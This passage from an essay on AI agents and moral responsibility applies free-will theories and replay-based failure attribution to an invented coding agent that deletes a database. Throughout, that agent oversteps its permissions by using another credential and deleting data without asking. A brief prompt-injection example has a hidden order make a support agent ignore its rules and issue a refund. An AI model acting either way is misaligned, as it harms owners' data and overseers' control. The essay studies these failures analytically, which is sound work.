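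List finds Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own, but he sets out criteria without asserting that any current system meets them. He also rejects the distinction between functional and physical free will, because he thinks free will exists only at the level of agency and the distinction makes the functional kind sound second-rate. Neither infers moral responsibility from free will alone. List says responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought, which he thinks most animals lack even if they have free will.

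### What one success or one failure proves

List's account is about whether an agent has options in general. The new dispositionalists' theory is more useful for judging a particular ability, such as whether this agent was able to leave this database alone. According to Fara, someone is able to do something in certain circumstances if she is disposed to do it when she tries in those circumstances. Vihvelin also counts dispositions to form intentions in response to one's beliefs and desires.

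Something can have a disposition without showing it. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, although it would not break if struck. Similarly, a person who can do a handstand does not lose the ability by standing on a shaky boat. The best-known example is J. L. Austin's golfer, who misses an easy putt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on abilities uses such a case against the conditional analysis, which holds that a person is able to do something only if she would do it if she tried. The golfer tried and missed, but as a good golfer she presumably had the ability to hole the ball. Likewise, an AI agent that deleted a database once may still have had the ability to leave databases alone.

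One success proves equally little. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it only in the sense that she did. Mele calls this a *simple* ability and contrasts it with an *intentional* ability, which requires some control over the result. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) mentions Anthony Kenny's example of pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls, where doing it once may be enough, presumably because nobody could do it by luck. Sparing a database is different because an agent that did nothing would also spare it.

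The invented 7% therefore has the wrong denominator for a test of ability. It counts deletions among all runs, while Fara's definition concerns runs in which the agent tried to keep the data safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent tried in 150 of the 200 runs and that none of the 14 deletions happened in those runs. It would be good at protecting data, and the problem would be that it did not always try. If instead it tried in only 20 runs and all 14 deletions happened in those, it would be bad at protecting data.

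It is also unclear how high the success rate must be. Romy Jaster's own theory requires success in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which the agent intends the act. But Vetter and Jaster point out that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although he nearly always fails when he tries. Dispositions normally require more reliability, which is one reason they doubt that abilities are dispositions. They also describe Betty, whose coma prevents any thought from starting but leaves intact every mechanism that would take her from one thought to the next. She has all the dispositions needed to add 279 and 315 in her head, but in a clear sense she cannot do it. An agent whose policy almost never lets it begin to ask is in a similar position, so dispositional accounts do not clearly escape Lehrer's objection to the conditional analysis.

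### Temperature zero

At temperature 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so every replay from the same state should give the same action. A fixed seed should also make replays identical. In practice, real systems do not always repeat exactly under either setting. Neither setting changes the scores the network computes.

We cannot even tell from the 7% which action the agent would repeat at temperature 0. Suppose for simplicity that a single word determines whether the agent deletes the database, and that at temperature 1 the word leading to deletion has a probability of 7%. If one harmless word has the other 93%, the agent never deletes the database at temperature 0. But if 19 harmless words share the 93% equally, each has just under 5%, so the word leading to deletion is the most probable and the agent deletes the database every time. An engineer could therefore change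 the deletion rate from 7% to 0% or to 100% by turning down the temperature, without retraining the model. It would be strange if the model gained or lost an ability as a result. One could reply that the setting belongs to the software and the software is part of the agent, but then we are comparing two slightly different agents.

Suppose that at temperature 0 the invented agent leaves the database intact in all 200 replays. The engineers then change "fix the login error" to "resolve the login error" in the task, and the agent deletes the database in all 200 replays. They try 100 wordings with the same meaning, and 6 of them lead to deletion. The outcome now varies with the wording instead of the random draws. Even 2,000 replays of the original task would not have revealed this, because they would all have used the same wording.

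On List's account, if the agent has the same beliefs and goals under both wordings, both actions are open to it in the coarse-grained sense. But if it then deletes the database under only one wording, those beliefs and goals don't make the difference, so it may not meet his condition of causal control. For a dispositionalist, the result bears on how robust the agent's ability is. Simon Kittle distinguishes *global* abilities, which someone can exercise in a wide range of circumstances, from *local* ones, like that of a tennis player who can serve only when there is hardly any wind. If replacing a word with a synonym changes whether the agent protects the database, its ability to protect it is at best rather local.

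Variation across draws is not sufficient for an ability that could matter to responsibility. A short script with no such ability could ignore its task, draw a random number and delete the database whenever the number was below 0.07, and over 200 runs it would have about the same record as the agent. Variation is not necessary either, if List or the dispositionalists are right. List prefers not to drink alcohol and orders something else every time he goes to a restaurant, but this does not show that he is unable to order wine. An agent at temperature 0 might ask for permission in every replay and still be able to proceed without asking when the owner has already approved the deletion. Libertarians will insist that the agent must be able to act otherwise given the same past, but fresh pseudorandom draws do not meet this requirement because they change the past.

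The 186 harmless runs rule out the excuse that the model always deletes the database when it starts from this state. They do not distinguish the agent from the script, and another thousand runs would not either. To do that, the engineers would have to change something that should matter to the decision, for instance by adding a note that the volume holds live customer data, which would not change the script's deletion rate of about 7%.

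## Can an AI agent respond to reasons and own its actions?

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out a theory of moral responsibility in a 1998 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers regard it as the best version of compatibilism. The theory holds that people are morally responsible for an act if they know enough about what they are doing and have *guidance control* over it. Someone has guidance control if the act comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds well enough to reasons. The "mechanism" is whatever process actually produced the act, such as ordinary deliberation. A script that deletes a database at random lacks guidance control because it doesn't respond to reasons and would delete the database whatever it held.

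Guidance control does not require alternatives. In the encyclopedia's example, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he wants to, and he would switch to the guitar if Jimi Hendrix asked him to. A demon, Jerry Garcia, plays the part of Frankfurt's Black: he would make Zappa keep playing the banjo if necessary, but he never has to. To find out what kind of process moved Zappa, we imagine Garcia absent and ask how that process would respond to Hendrix's request. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, explains that such imagined cases matter because they show what the actual process was like, not because Zappa had access to them. He calls his position *semicompatibilism* because it holds that responsibility is compatible with determinism even if determinism rules out alternatives.

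### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Fischer and Ravizza divide responding to reasons into *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons, and *reactivity*, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* illustrates both with Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz. She would not stop for $100, but she needs money and would stop for $1,000. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, we would doubt her sanity. If her mother had an accident and Matilda said that she really ought to go and help but kept waltzing, she would be receptive to that reason without reacting to it.

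Fischer and Ravizza demand more receptivity (recognising reasons) than reactivity (acting on them). The reasons that someone would recognise have to form an intelligible pattern and include some moral ones. For reactivity, it is enough that the mechanism that produces the action would lead to a different act in at least one case where there was good reason for it. They set a lower standard for reactivity because people who knowingly do wrong recognise a reason and fail to act on it, so a theory that made responsibility depend on acting on every good reason would excuse them all.

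This suggests a test for an AI agent. Engineers hold the mechanism fixed, vary the strength of a reason against deletion, and record the deletion rate. Suppose that they attach different notes to the storage volume and try two agents, with these invented results:

| Note on the volume | Deletions in 200 runs, steady agent | Deletions in 200 runs, erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 14 |
| Old log files that someone may want | 12 | 1 |
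| A colleague's test data, a day's work to rebuild | 8 | 17 |
| Live customer data, with a separate backup | 4 | 0 |
| Live customer data, no other copy | 1 | 13 |

Without a note, the two agents have the same rate, so resampling the original task would not have distinguished them. Both agents also react to something, because the falls from 14 to 1 and from 14 to 0 are almost certainly not chance, though the difference between 14 and 12 could easily be. The erratic agent is like the Matilda who turns down $1,001. It spares customer data that the company could restore but often deletes the only copy, and no sensible view of what matters would produce that pattern.

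Fischer and Ravizza's one-case standard needs some adjustment for an agent that samples its actions. A single run in which the database survives doesn't show that the agent responded to a note, because the database also survived in 186 runs without one. Engineers have to look for a change in the rate, and an apparent change can be due to chance. If they try 20 different notes on the random script, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 64% chance that the script will seem to react to at least one note.

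The table also doesn't show whether the steady agent is receptive to *moral* reasons. It may stop because deleting live data would spoil the repair it was asked to make. The engineers could test this by describing a harm to strangers that doesn't affect the repair. Receptivity to any kind of reason is harder to measure than reactivity. If the agent writes in its plan that the volume holds the only copy and then deletes it, it looks like Matilda with her injured mother. If the plan never mentions the note, the agent may have missed it, or the note may have affected the outcome without appearing in the plan. Experiments on real models, described in a later section, have the same problem.

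Some philosophers would not accept even a perfectly steady pattern of behaviour as evidence of responding to reasons. A thermostat, for example, reacts very steadily to the temperature without responding to reasons. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models and meaning, traces through the literature the sceptical view that current systems act in accordance with reasons without acting *for* them. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, agrees with Fischer and Ravizza that the free will needed for responsibility consists of reasons-responsiveness and ownership, but denies that language models have either. Keshet thinks that a model's words have meaning only because people interpret them, just as a thermometer's "22°C" is about the temperature only because people read it that way. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, came to the opposite conclusion after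 finding that models adjusted their choices in moral dilemmas when they received new information. Keshet could accept all of Porter's results, since they are evidence about behaviour and the dispute is over how to interpret it.

Keshet's argument relies partly on a description of training in which a model only learns to predict human-written text. But developers also train coding agents by rewarding actions the model itself sampled, and in that training a command either works or fails. This makes it harder to maintain that the model's words connect only to other words, though it doesn't settle whether they mean anything to the model.

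### What counts as the same mechanism?

The test requires engineers to hold the mechanism fixed, but Fischer and Ravizza offer no general rule for telling one mechanism from another, relying instead on examples and intuition. In an AI agent, at least three things could count as the mechanism.

The first candidate for the mechanism is the model's weights. The same weights may run in thousands of products, each with its own *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's task. If the weights are the mechanism, then a run under a prompt requiring caution is evidence about an agent that deleted a database under a prompt to finish every job without asking. Nearly any capable model would then count as responsive to reasons, because some prompt would make it careful, even if it was not responsive under the prompt it had when it acted.

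Engineers could instead hold fixed the weights together with the system prompt. This is closer to Ishtiyaque Haji's proposal for human beings, which holds fixed the desire that led to the act, whatever gives that desire its strength, and the person's values. A system prompt often sets an agent's priorities, so it is natural to include it in the mechanism. But adding "never delete a volume" to the system prompt then creates a new mechanism, so engineers have to put the reasons they are testing in the user's message or in a tool result. The network receives all of this as one continuous text, which makes the boundary look rather artificial. It is also unclear how to treat the agent's own plan, because once the agent has written that it will delete the volume, the plan is both a product of the mechanism and an input to the next step. And if engineers fix everything, including every word and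 the random seed, only one action can follow, so there is nothing left to test.

The third candidate is the whole deployed system. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates the coordinating software from the language model and the tools, and these can differ in how they respond. For example, the wrapper that a dishonest manager installed replaces any request for permission with a delete command. If the agent always asks when it does not delete, the whole system deletes the database in 200 of 200 runs with every note in the table, even if the model inside is the steady one. If an honest manager installs a guard that blocks delete commands on any volume labelled as live, the erratic model's deletions of live data fall to zero. The company is safer, but the model is no better at recognising a reason.

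If we want to know whether the agent itself might be to blame, the weights and system prompt together seem the best unit to examine, because they include the priorities under which the agent acted and exclude programs that override it. The whole system may be the right unit for other purposes, for instance if we treat people's control over a system as a kind of reasons-responsiveness. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, doubts that anyone knows how to identify the mechanisms behind an AI system's actions. Engineers are better placed to do this than psychologists because they can list exactly what they held fixed, but they can't find out which list is right by doing more runs.

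Carl Ginet suggested avoiding the problem by dropping mechanisms and asking whether *the agent as he actually was* would have responded to other reasons. Fischer replied that we would then need to know which features make up the agent as he actually was, which raises the same problem. Carolina Sartorio also drops mechanisms, but she counts absent reasons among the causes of an act, so Zappa keeps playing the banjo partly because Hendrix did not ask him to stop. On her view, the lack of a note may be one cause of the deletion. The engineers could check this directly by adding a note, but they would still have to decide what else to leave unchanged.

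### Is one reaction enough?

Fischer and Ravizza require only one reaction because they think that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Alfred Mele's counterexample is Fred, whose agoraphobia is so strong that he has not left his house in ten years. He would leave if it were on fire, so under their theory he is responsible for staying indoors, which seems harsh. We can imagine a similar coding agent that deletes the database in about 190 of 200 runs with each note in the table, but in none if the note adds that a hospital needs the data to keep patients alive.

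Fischer and Ravizza had considered a similar case. Brown is addicted to a drug called Plezu and resists it only when an unusually strong reason gives him "considerably more energy or focus". They concluded that a different mechanism operates on those occasions, so they are not evidence of what Brown's ordinary mechanism can do. Michael McKenna objected that nothing supports this reading and suggested that Brown may have one mechanism, which reacts only to strong reasons. The dispute matters in practice for AI agents because many models write out their reasoning before they act and may write far more of it after an alarming note. If the hospital note leads the agent to write 3,000 words of reasoning instead of 300, engineers have to decide whether they are still testing the same mechanism, and that decision determines whether the agent passes.

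Fischer later said that he could accept a stricter condition. He imagined "spheres of responsiveness" and suggested that reacting only in the outer spheres, as Fred does to a fire, might not be enough for responsibility. He did not say where to draw the borders. With any sensible border, the steady agent would meet the condition and the one that stops only for the hospital would not, but there will be agents in between.

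McKenna and Paul Russell raised another problem. We blame a person for ignoring a particular reason, such as the fact that the data belongs to customers. If determinism is true and everything else stays the same, she would ignore that reason every time. Her reactivity then consists in how she would respond to *other* reasons, not the one we blame her for ignoring. Fischer answers in *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith* (2006) that it is enough for the mechanism to have a general power to respond to that very reason, even if the person could not have used that power at that moment.

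It is hard to check whether a human being has such a power, but resampling provides some evidence for an AI agent. When the note said that there was no other copy, the steady agent deleted the database in only one of 200 runs, all with the same weights and system prompt. Without a note, the database survived in only 186 runs, so the note probably made a difference. This does not show that the agent could have heeded the note in the one bad run, given the random numbers it drew, but Fischer does not require that.

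### Making the mechanism one's own

Suppose that somebody secretly installs a reasons-responsive mechanism in a person's head. Fischer and Ravizza do not want to hold the person responsible for what it does, so they add that the mechanism must be the person's own. People come to own their mechanisms by *taking responsibility* for them, usually as they grow up. This involves three conditions:

1. They see that their choices and actions have effects in the world.
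2. They accept that they are fair targets of *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment and gratitude, for what they do.
3. They hold these views of themselves because of the evidence, in an appropriate way.

The second condition has the awkward consequence that people escape responsibility if they do not see themselves as fair targets of blame. *Replies* (Fischer and Ravizza 2000) retells Mele's example of Phil, who spends too much time in London and comes to believe that determinism is true and that moral responsibility is only a useful myth. Phil is otherwise sane and in control of himself, but the condition exempts him. Fischer came to think that he could drop this condition and keep the other two. It would be even more awkward for AI, because a developer could exempt a model from responsibility by training it to describe itself as a mere tool.

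### When other people chose the agent's values

Derk Pereboom argues that a person can meet all of these conditions and still not be responsible. He describes four cases in which Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which makes his reasoning more egoistic and guarantees that he will decide to kill.
2. They program him at the beginning of his life so that he will later reason in this way.
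3. Nobody tampers with his brain, but he grows up in a community that instils the same egoism.
4. He grows up normally in a world where determinism is true, and comes to reason the same way.

Most people excuse Plum in the first case. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. He thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined what he did in all four cases.

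The argument works against Fischer and Ravizza only if Plum has guidance control in the first case. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom ensures this with invented numbers. The neuroscientists induce exactly 15 "egoistic strength units", the minimum that will lead to murder that day. If Plum had just heard that a journal had accepted his paper, murder would have required 16 units, and he would have let White live. His mechanism therefore reacts to circumstances. As for ownership, Pereboom points out that disappointing news can lead people to behave badly and a nasty smell can make them judge others more harshly, yet we still consider their reasoning their own.

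Mele's *zygote argument* involves designing a person rather than tampering with an existing one. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* reprints a version in which the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. Knowing the laws and current state of her deterministic universe, she assembles a zygote that will grow into Ernie, who will bring the event about. If Ernie is not responsible, and his origin does not differ in any relevant respect from other people's in such a universe, then nobody there is responsible.

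An AI agent's history resembles these stories more than a human life does. An attacker who hides text in a file to make the model reckless just before it acts does roughly what the neuroscientists do in the first case. A developer who trained a model so that it would delete databases would resemble Diana. More typically, a developer rewards a model for finishing tasks, and as a side effect it stops asking for permission. This is somewhat like Plum's upbringing in the third case. The fourth case has no real counterpart, since people chose every model's training data and rewards.

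McKenna distinguishes two ways of answering such arguments. A *soft-line* reply accepts that the manipulated person is not responsible and looks for a difference between him and the rest of us. The difference might be that the manipulator intended the act. Diana planned what Ernie did, whereas the developers presumably never planned a deletion. But De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, one of the sweetest people alive until an electromagnetic storm changes her values overnight and she decides to kill her neighbour. If Natalie is not responsible, the lack of a manipulator isn't enough to make someone responsible, and an AI agent would be no more responsible for a deletion that resulted from a side effect of training than for one its developers had planned.

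Mele suggests a different soft line, on which people are not responsible if a process that bypassed their ability to assess their values gave them values they cannot shed. This explains Natalie's case, because she already had a mind and a character for the storm to bypass, but not Ernie's, because he had neither when Diana made him. A model at the start of training is in Ernie's position, while later retraining is more like Natalie's storm. If a company retrains a careful model never to ask for permission, the retraining may bypass the model's ability to assess its values, provided it had that ability in the first place.

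Randomness does not make the agent responsible either. De Marco and Cyr adapt a case of Mele's in which manipulators change a gentle woman called Paru much as the storm changed Natalie. Nothing then determines whether she will kill a neighbour, kill his twin or faint. She kills the neighbour, and many people still would not hold her responsible. By the same reasoning, the 186 harmless runs do not make the coding agent any more responsible for values that other people gave it.

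On a *hard-line* reply, the manipulated person is responsible. Harry Frankfurt thought so because circumstances beyond our control shape everyone, and he saw no reason to care whether those circumstances included a manipulator. McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument. An open-minded person should start out undecided about whether the ordinary Plum of the fourth case is responsible, and if there is no relevant difference between neighbouring cases, she should end up undecided about the first. This reply supports an AI agent's responsibility less than it supports Plum's, because everyone grants that Plum is the kind of being who can be responsible and disputes only whether his history excuses him. The reply could show that training doesn't excuse an AI agent that otherwise qualifies as responsible, but it gives no reason to think any AI agent qualifies.

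Some philosophers take a middle position. Montminy and Tinney, whom De Marco and Cyr cite, argue that Plum is less blameworthy in the first case because doing the right thing was harder for him, since he refrains in only a small proportion of similar situations. On this view, the rates in a replay measure how hard it was to do the right thing. The coding agent spared the database in 93% of the invented runs, so by this standard sparing it was not hard. In his reply to Pereboom, Fischer held that Plum is morally responsible in all four cases but need not be blameworthy. For him, responsibility depends on how we play "the cards that are dealt us", while blame also depends on how we came by our values. He uses "responsible" here in a weaker sense than usual, to mean that someone is a candidate for blame, whether or not they deserve any. A trained agent with guidance control could be responsible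 in that sense without ever deserving blame.

### A model that says it takes responsibility

Developers could train a coding agent to write, after every accident, that it takes full responsibility. That statement would be weak evidence of ownership, since the agent would write it whatever it had done. But we cannot rule out ownership just because training produced it. As Pereboom notes, Fischer and Ravizza accept that a manipulator could cause someone to meet their conditions for responsibility. Children also learn from their parents to say sorry long before they understand why. They later see what their actions do to other people and come to base their view of themselves on that evidence.

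Engineers can test for this connection. After the database disappears, they give the agent one of two logs, one showing that its own command deleted the data and the other showing that a scheduled job did. Suppose the agent accepts responsibility in 190 of 200 runs with the first log (the numbers here are invented). If it also does so in 185 of 200 runs with the second, it is repeating a formula. If it does so in only 6, its statements at least depend on the evidence about its own part in the loss. That would support the first and third conditions, although it shows only that the agent can identify itself as a cause.

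Fleig-Goldstein would look for more than an apology. On an account he takes from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, being committed to a norm requires being prepared to accept criticism for violating it and to try to do better. Engineers could test for this by letting the run continue after the apology, giving the agent another task where a stray credential is available, and seeing whether it asks permission this time. Keshet would remain unconvinced however well the agent behaved, because he thinks a model has no perspective from which to regard an action as its own.

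The second condition, that the agent accepts it is a fair target of blame, is the hardest to test because nearly all the evidence for it is what the agent says about itself. Suppose the developers retrain the model to say it is only a tool, but it still handles credentials, notes and logs exactly as before. It would be strange if the retraining changed whether anyone could blame it for a deletion. That is a good reason to drop the condition for AI agents, as Fischer was willing to do for Phil.

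## How can a run be replayed to test what the agent would have done?

The 7% deletion rate in the invented case is for whole runs, so it does not show where a run goes wrong. The action that did the damage may not be the step where the run went wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) illustrates this with a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden order to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the purchase, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The refund command only carries out a decision made one step earlier. To find that decision, Shah returns to each step of a run in turn, redraws or changes something there, and lets the agent continue.

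The method treats a run as a *structural causal model*, which is a set of variables with a rule for how each one gets its value. For an AI agent, the rules are roughly

$$a_k = f(s_k, u_k), \qquad o_k = g(a_k, e_k), \qquad s_{k+1} = (s_k, a_k, o_k)$$

Here *s<sub>k</sub>* is the text that the model reads at step *k*, *u<sub>k</sub>* is the random draws, and *a<sub>k</sub>* is the resulting action. The tool result *o<sub>k</sub>* depends on the action and on *e<sub>k</sub>*, the state of the files and services outside the model. At the next step, the model reads the old text with the action and result added. An outcome function scores the finished run, for example 1 if the database is gone and 0 if it is still there. An intervention overrides one of these rules at one step and leaves the others in force, so the agent still chooses all its later actions.

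*Causal Agent Replay* has five operations:

- *Resample*: draw the action again from the same policy.
- *Action*: force a particular action, such as reporting the credential error to the owner.
- *Observation*: replace a tool result, for instance with one showing that the volume holds live data.
- *Context*: edit the earlier text, for instance by adding a rule about storage volumes.
- *Policy*: let a different model take over from that step.

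Resampling tests the fresh-draw reading of "could have acted otherwise". Replacing a tool result or editing the context tests the different-reasons reading. Engineers could use either method to attach notes to a volume. Swapping the model tests one kind of different design. Forcing an action tests none of these readings, because the engineers choose that action instead of the agent. Since the policy is random, a single continuation is weak evidence. Shah therefore runs each operation many times and reports how often the harm follows, with a confidence interval.

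### Finding the decisive step

Suppose that engineers take one of the 14 invented runs that ended in deletion. They keep everything before a given step as it was, redraw that step, let the agent continue, and repeat this 200 times. They do the same for each of the three steps:

| Where the engineers resume the run | Deletions in 200 resamples |
|---|---|
| Before step 1, where the agent meets the credential error | 14 |
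| Before step 2, where it decides to use another credential | 40 |
| Before step 3, where it calls the delete command | 200 |

The original run ended in deletion, so redrawing step 1 lowers the deletion rate from 100% to 7%, a drop of 93 points. Redrawing step 2 lowers it by 80 points, and redrawing step 3 has no effect. If we blamed the step with the largest effect, we would blame step 1, where the agent only ran into an error.

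Step 1 has such a large effect because redrawing a step also redraws every later step. The agent chooses again at step 2, where it usually leaves the other credential alone. Even if every run hit the same error, so that nothing the agent did at step 1 mattered, redrawing step 1 would still leave the database intact 80% of the time.

Shah's solution is the *point-of-commitment* rule, which picks the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome. Redrawing counts as changing the outcome if the confidence interval for the effect excludes zero. In the invented run, the rule picks step 2, where the agent decided to use the other credential. After that decision, the agent deleted the database in all 200 continuations, so the decisive step was the decision rather than the delete command.

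Most defenders of the principle of alternative possibilities accept an earlier chance to avoid the act as enough. Although the agent had practically no chance by step 3, it had one in the fresh-draw sense at step 2, where it left the database intact in 160 of 200 redraws.

The rule's answer can depend on the number of samples. A policy gives almost every action some probability, so with enough redraws of the delete command, a few would probably spare the database. If 5 out of 200 did, the interval would exclude zero and the rule would pick step 3, even though the agent was almost certain to delete the database by then. Engineers can guard against this by checking how much the deletion rate rises from one row of the table to the next. The agent's action at step 1 raised the rate from 7% to 20%, and its action at step 2 raised it to 100%. If 5 of the 200 redraws at step 3 spared the database,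 the second rise would end at 97.5%, which would still make it much the larger increase.

Shah validated the method only on synthetic models with known answers. In one, the middle of three steps determines the outcome, and the method correctly identified that step. Resampling one step at a time cannot handle a failure that occurs only when two steps both go wrong, so Shah divides the credit in such cases using Shapley values, a method from game theory.

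### Was there an action that would have saved the run?

Resampling tests whether this agent would have done otherwise. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, test whether there was any action that would have saved the run. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three corrections that change as little as possible. The researchers put each correction in place of the original step and work out how the rest of the run would go. The step's *causal responsibility score* is

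$$\mathrm{CRS}(i) = \max_{k \in \{1,2,3\}} \mathbf{1}[\text{the run succeeds with correction } k \text{ at step } i]$$

so a step scores 1 if any of the three corrections saves the run, and 0 otherwise.

In the invented case, the engineers could replace the delete command with a message asking the owner for permission. If the owner refuses and the agent obeys, the database survives and step 3 scores 1, even though it was deleted in all 200 redraws at step 3. Both results can be true because the tools allowed a better action that the agent would practically never have taken from there. This correction answers Widerker's question, "What should I have done instead?" But it comes from a model that had been told about the failure, so it is not evidence that the agent would have thought of it.

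Luck also raises the score. Suppose a correction to step 1 makes no difference, and the agent then samples its later actions again. It still has an 80% chance of leaving the database alone, so the chance that at least one of three useless corrections seems to work is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%.

Bonagiri and colleagues repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but they executed the corrected run only for programming tasks. For the mathematics, question-answering and medical browsing tasks, which account for 354 of the repairs, they relied on a prediction of how the run would end.

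Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, account for luck by comparing each replacement action with a placebo, which is the agent's original action. They restore the state before a step, insert the replacement, let the same agent continue five times and count the successes. They then do the same with the original action and subtract that count from the first. Suppose that replacing step 1 of the invented run lets the database survive in 190 of 200 continuations. In the placebo, the agent repeats its original step 1 and continues from step 2, and the database survives in 160 of 200. The replacement's estimated effect is therefore 15 percentage points instead of 95.

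This correction can be large. When Canale and Soulis repeated the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step of a failed run, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded anyway. The 62 failed runs they studied came from small models doing back-office work for a simulated online shop. Of the 13 models that proposed repairs, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. Canale and Soulis also removed free text from each replacement action so that the models couldn't use it to give the agent advice.

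One failed run suggests that a run need not have a single decisive step. The agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five under the placebo. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to success in three of five, compared with none. Another model changed a refund amount at step 42, and the agent then failed all five times, though it succeeded in three of five without the change.

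Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, define the decisive step differently, as the earliest change to a database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. By this definition, the decisive step in the invented run is the delete command, because until then the database was intact and anyone could have stopped the agent. They found such a step in only 66 of 596 failures of customer-service agents. In most of the others, the agent had given up while the goal could still be achieved.

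So the engineers have to say what they mean by "decisive". The agent became committed at step 2, the loss became irreversible at step 3, and a better action at any of the three steps could have saved the data. Step 2 is the relevant step if we want to know what the agent would have done. Someone designing a safeguard might care more about step 3, because a confirmation prompt there would stop the deletion regardless of what led the agent to it.

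### New draws and counterfactuals

A company that has lost its data may ask whether the database would have survived that particular run if there had been a warning. Resampling with a warning added shows how often the database survives in new runs, but it does not quite answer this question. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) takes the distinction between interventions and counterfactuals from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. An intervention shows what happens when we add the warning, while a counterfactual also keeps the randomness of the original run.

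In a separate invented case, a warning lowers the chance that the agent deletes the database from 20% to 10%. We want to know what share of the runs that deleted it without the warning would still have done so with the warning. We use each of 100 sets of random draws twice, once without the warning and once with it. Twenty sets lead to deletion without the warning, and ten do with it. If all ten are among the twenty, the answer is 50%. If none are, it is 0%. If the second run instead uses draws independent of the first, it is about 10%.

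In general, if the chance of deletion is *p* without the warning and *q* with it, the share lies between

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p+q-1)}{p} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\min(p,\,q)}{p}$$

More runs will not narrow this range, because every way of pairing the draws produces the same two rates. Beckers's *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* gives a simple example in which changing the pairing moves the answer from 0 to 100%.

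One might expect that reusing the same random number would settle the matter. But in the sampling method that Beckers describes, each option gets a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1, in a fixed order, and the software takes the option whose stretch contains the random number. Suppose that the agent has three options in this order:

| | Ask | Delete | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 |
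| With the warning | 0 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |

The two stretches for "delete" do not overlap, so no random number leads to deletion both times, and the answer is 0%. If "delete" came first in the order, its stretches would be 0 to 0.2 and 0 to 0.1, and the answer would be 50%. But the order in which the software happens to list the options should not determine whether a warning would have saved the data.

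Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a pairing that does not depend on the order. In *Gumbel-max sampling*, the software draws a separate random number *g<sub>t</sub>* for every possible token *t*, from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability *p<sub>t</sub>* and picks the token with the highest total:

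$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_t \left( \log p_t + g_t \right)$$

Over many draws, each token comes up in proportion to its probability. To generate a counterfactual, engineers change the input, recompute the probabilities with the network, and add the same random numbers as before.

The software can then switch only to a token whose probability has grown by a larger factor, or shrunk by less, than that of the original token. Suppose it picks A when A has a probability of 60% and B has 40%. If a change to the input raises A to 70%, B falls to 30%, so the software will pick A again. In the table above, the warning halves the probability of deleting, and no option shrinks by more than that, so adding the warning never switches a run to deletion. All the runs that delete the database with the warning would therefore also have deleted it without one, and the answer is 50%.

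To replay a run with a changed input, Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every token. Storing only the seed is not enough, because the changed input can be longer or shorter, and the random draws then no longer line up with the tokens. If those states were not stored, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* can draw random numbers that are consistent with the text the model produced. Both methods need access to the model's probabilities and sampler. Beckers points out that users of the most popular commercial models do not have this access.

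Beckers also objects to the Gumbel method in principle. It favours counterfactuals that stay close to what actually happened, which is useful for some purposes but makes it harder to find small changes with large effects. Beckers does not want to copy what the real sampler does either, because if a program takes its seed from the clock, the answer to "what if there had been a warning?" could change if we also supposed that it had been Wednesday.

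Beckers prefers to treat the model as truly random, as its designers intended. On this view, the original draw gives no information about what would have happened with a different input, so we can test the counterfactual by running the model again with the warning, and the answer is 10%.

The choice between 10% and 50% depends on what we want the counterfactual for, and no experiment can settle it. But the engineers may not need to choose, because under any pairing, at least half of the runs that deleted the database would not have done so with the warning. A stronger reason not to delete gives a tighter bound. Adding a note that there was no other copy cut the steady agent's deletions from 14 to 1 in 200 runs. If we treat those rates as exact, at most one in 14 of its deletions would still have happened with the note, under any pairing.

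### Does the replay start from the same state?

All these tests assume that engineers can restore the agent to an earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, checked this assumption at Salesforce. They used a scripted agent with no language model, so any difference between runs had to come from the restored environment. Its tools failed at random in either 5% or 20% of calls. At each of 24 states, they saved a snapshot, restored a byte-for-byte identical copy, and compared the run that followed with the live run. The runs diverged in 9 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 at the 20% rate.

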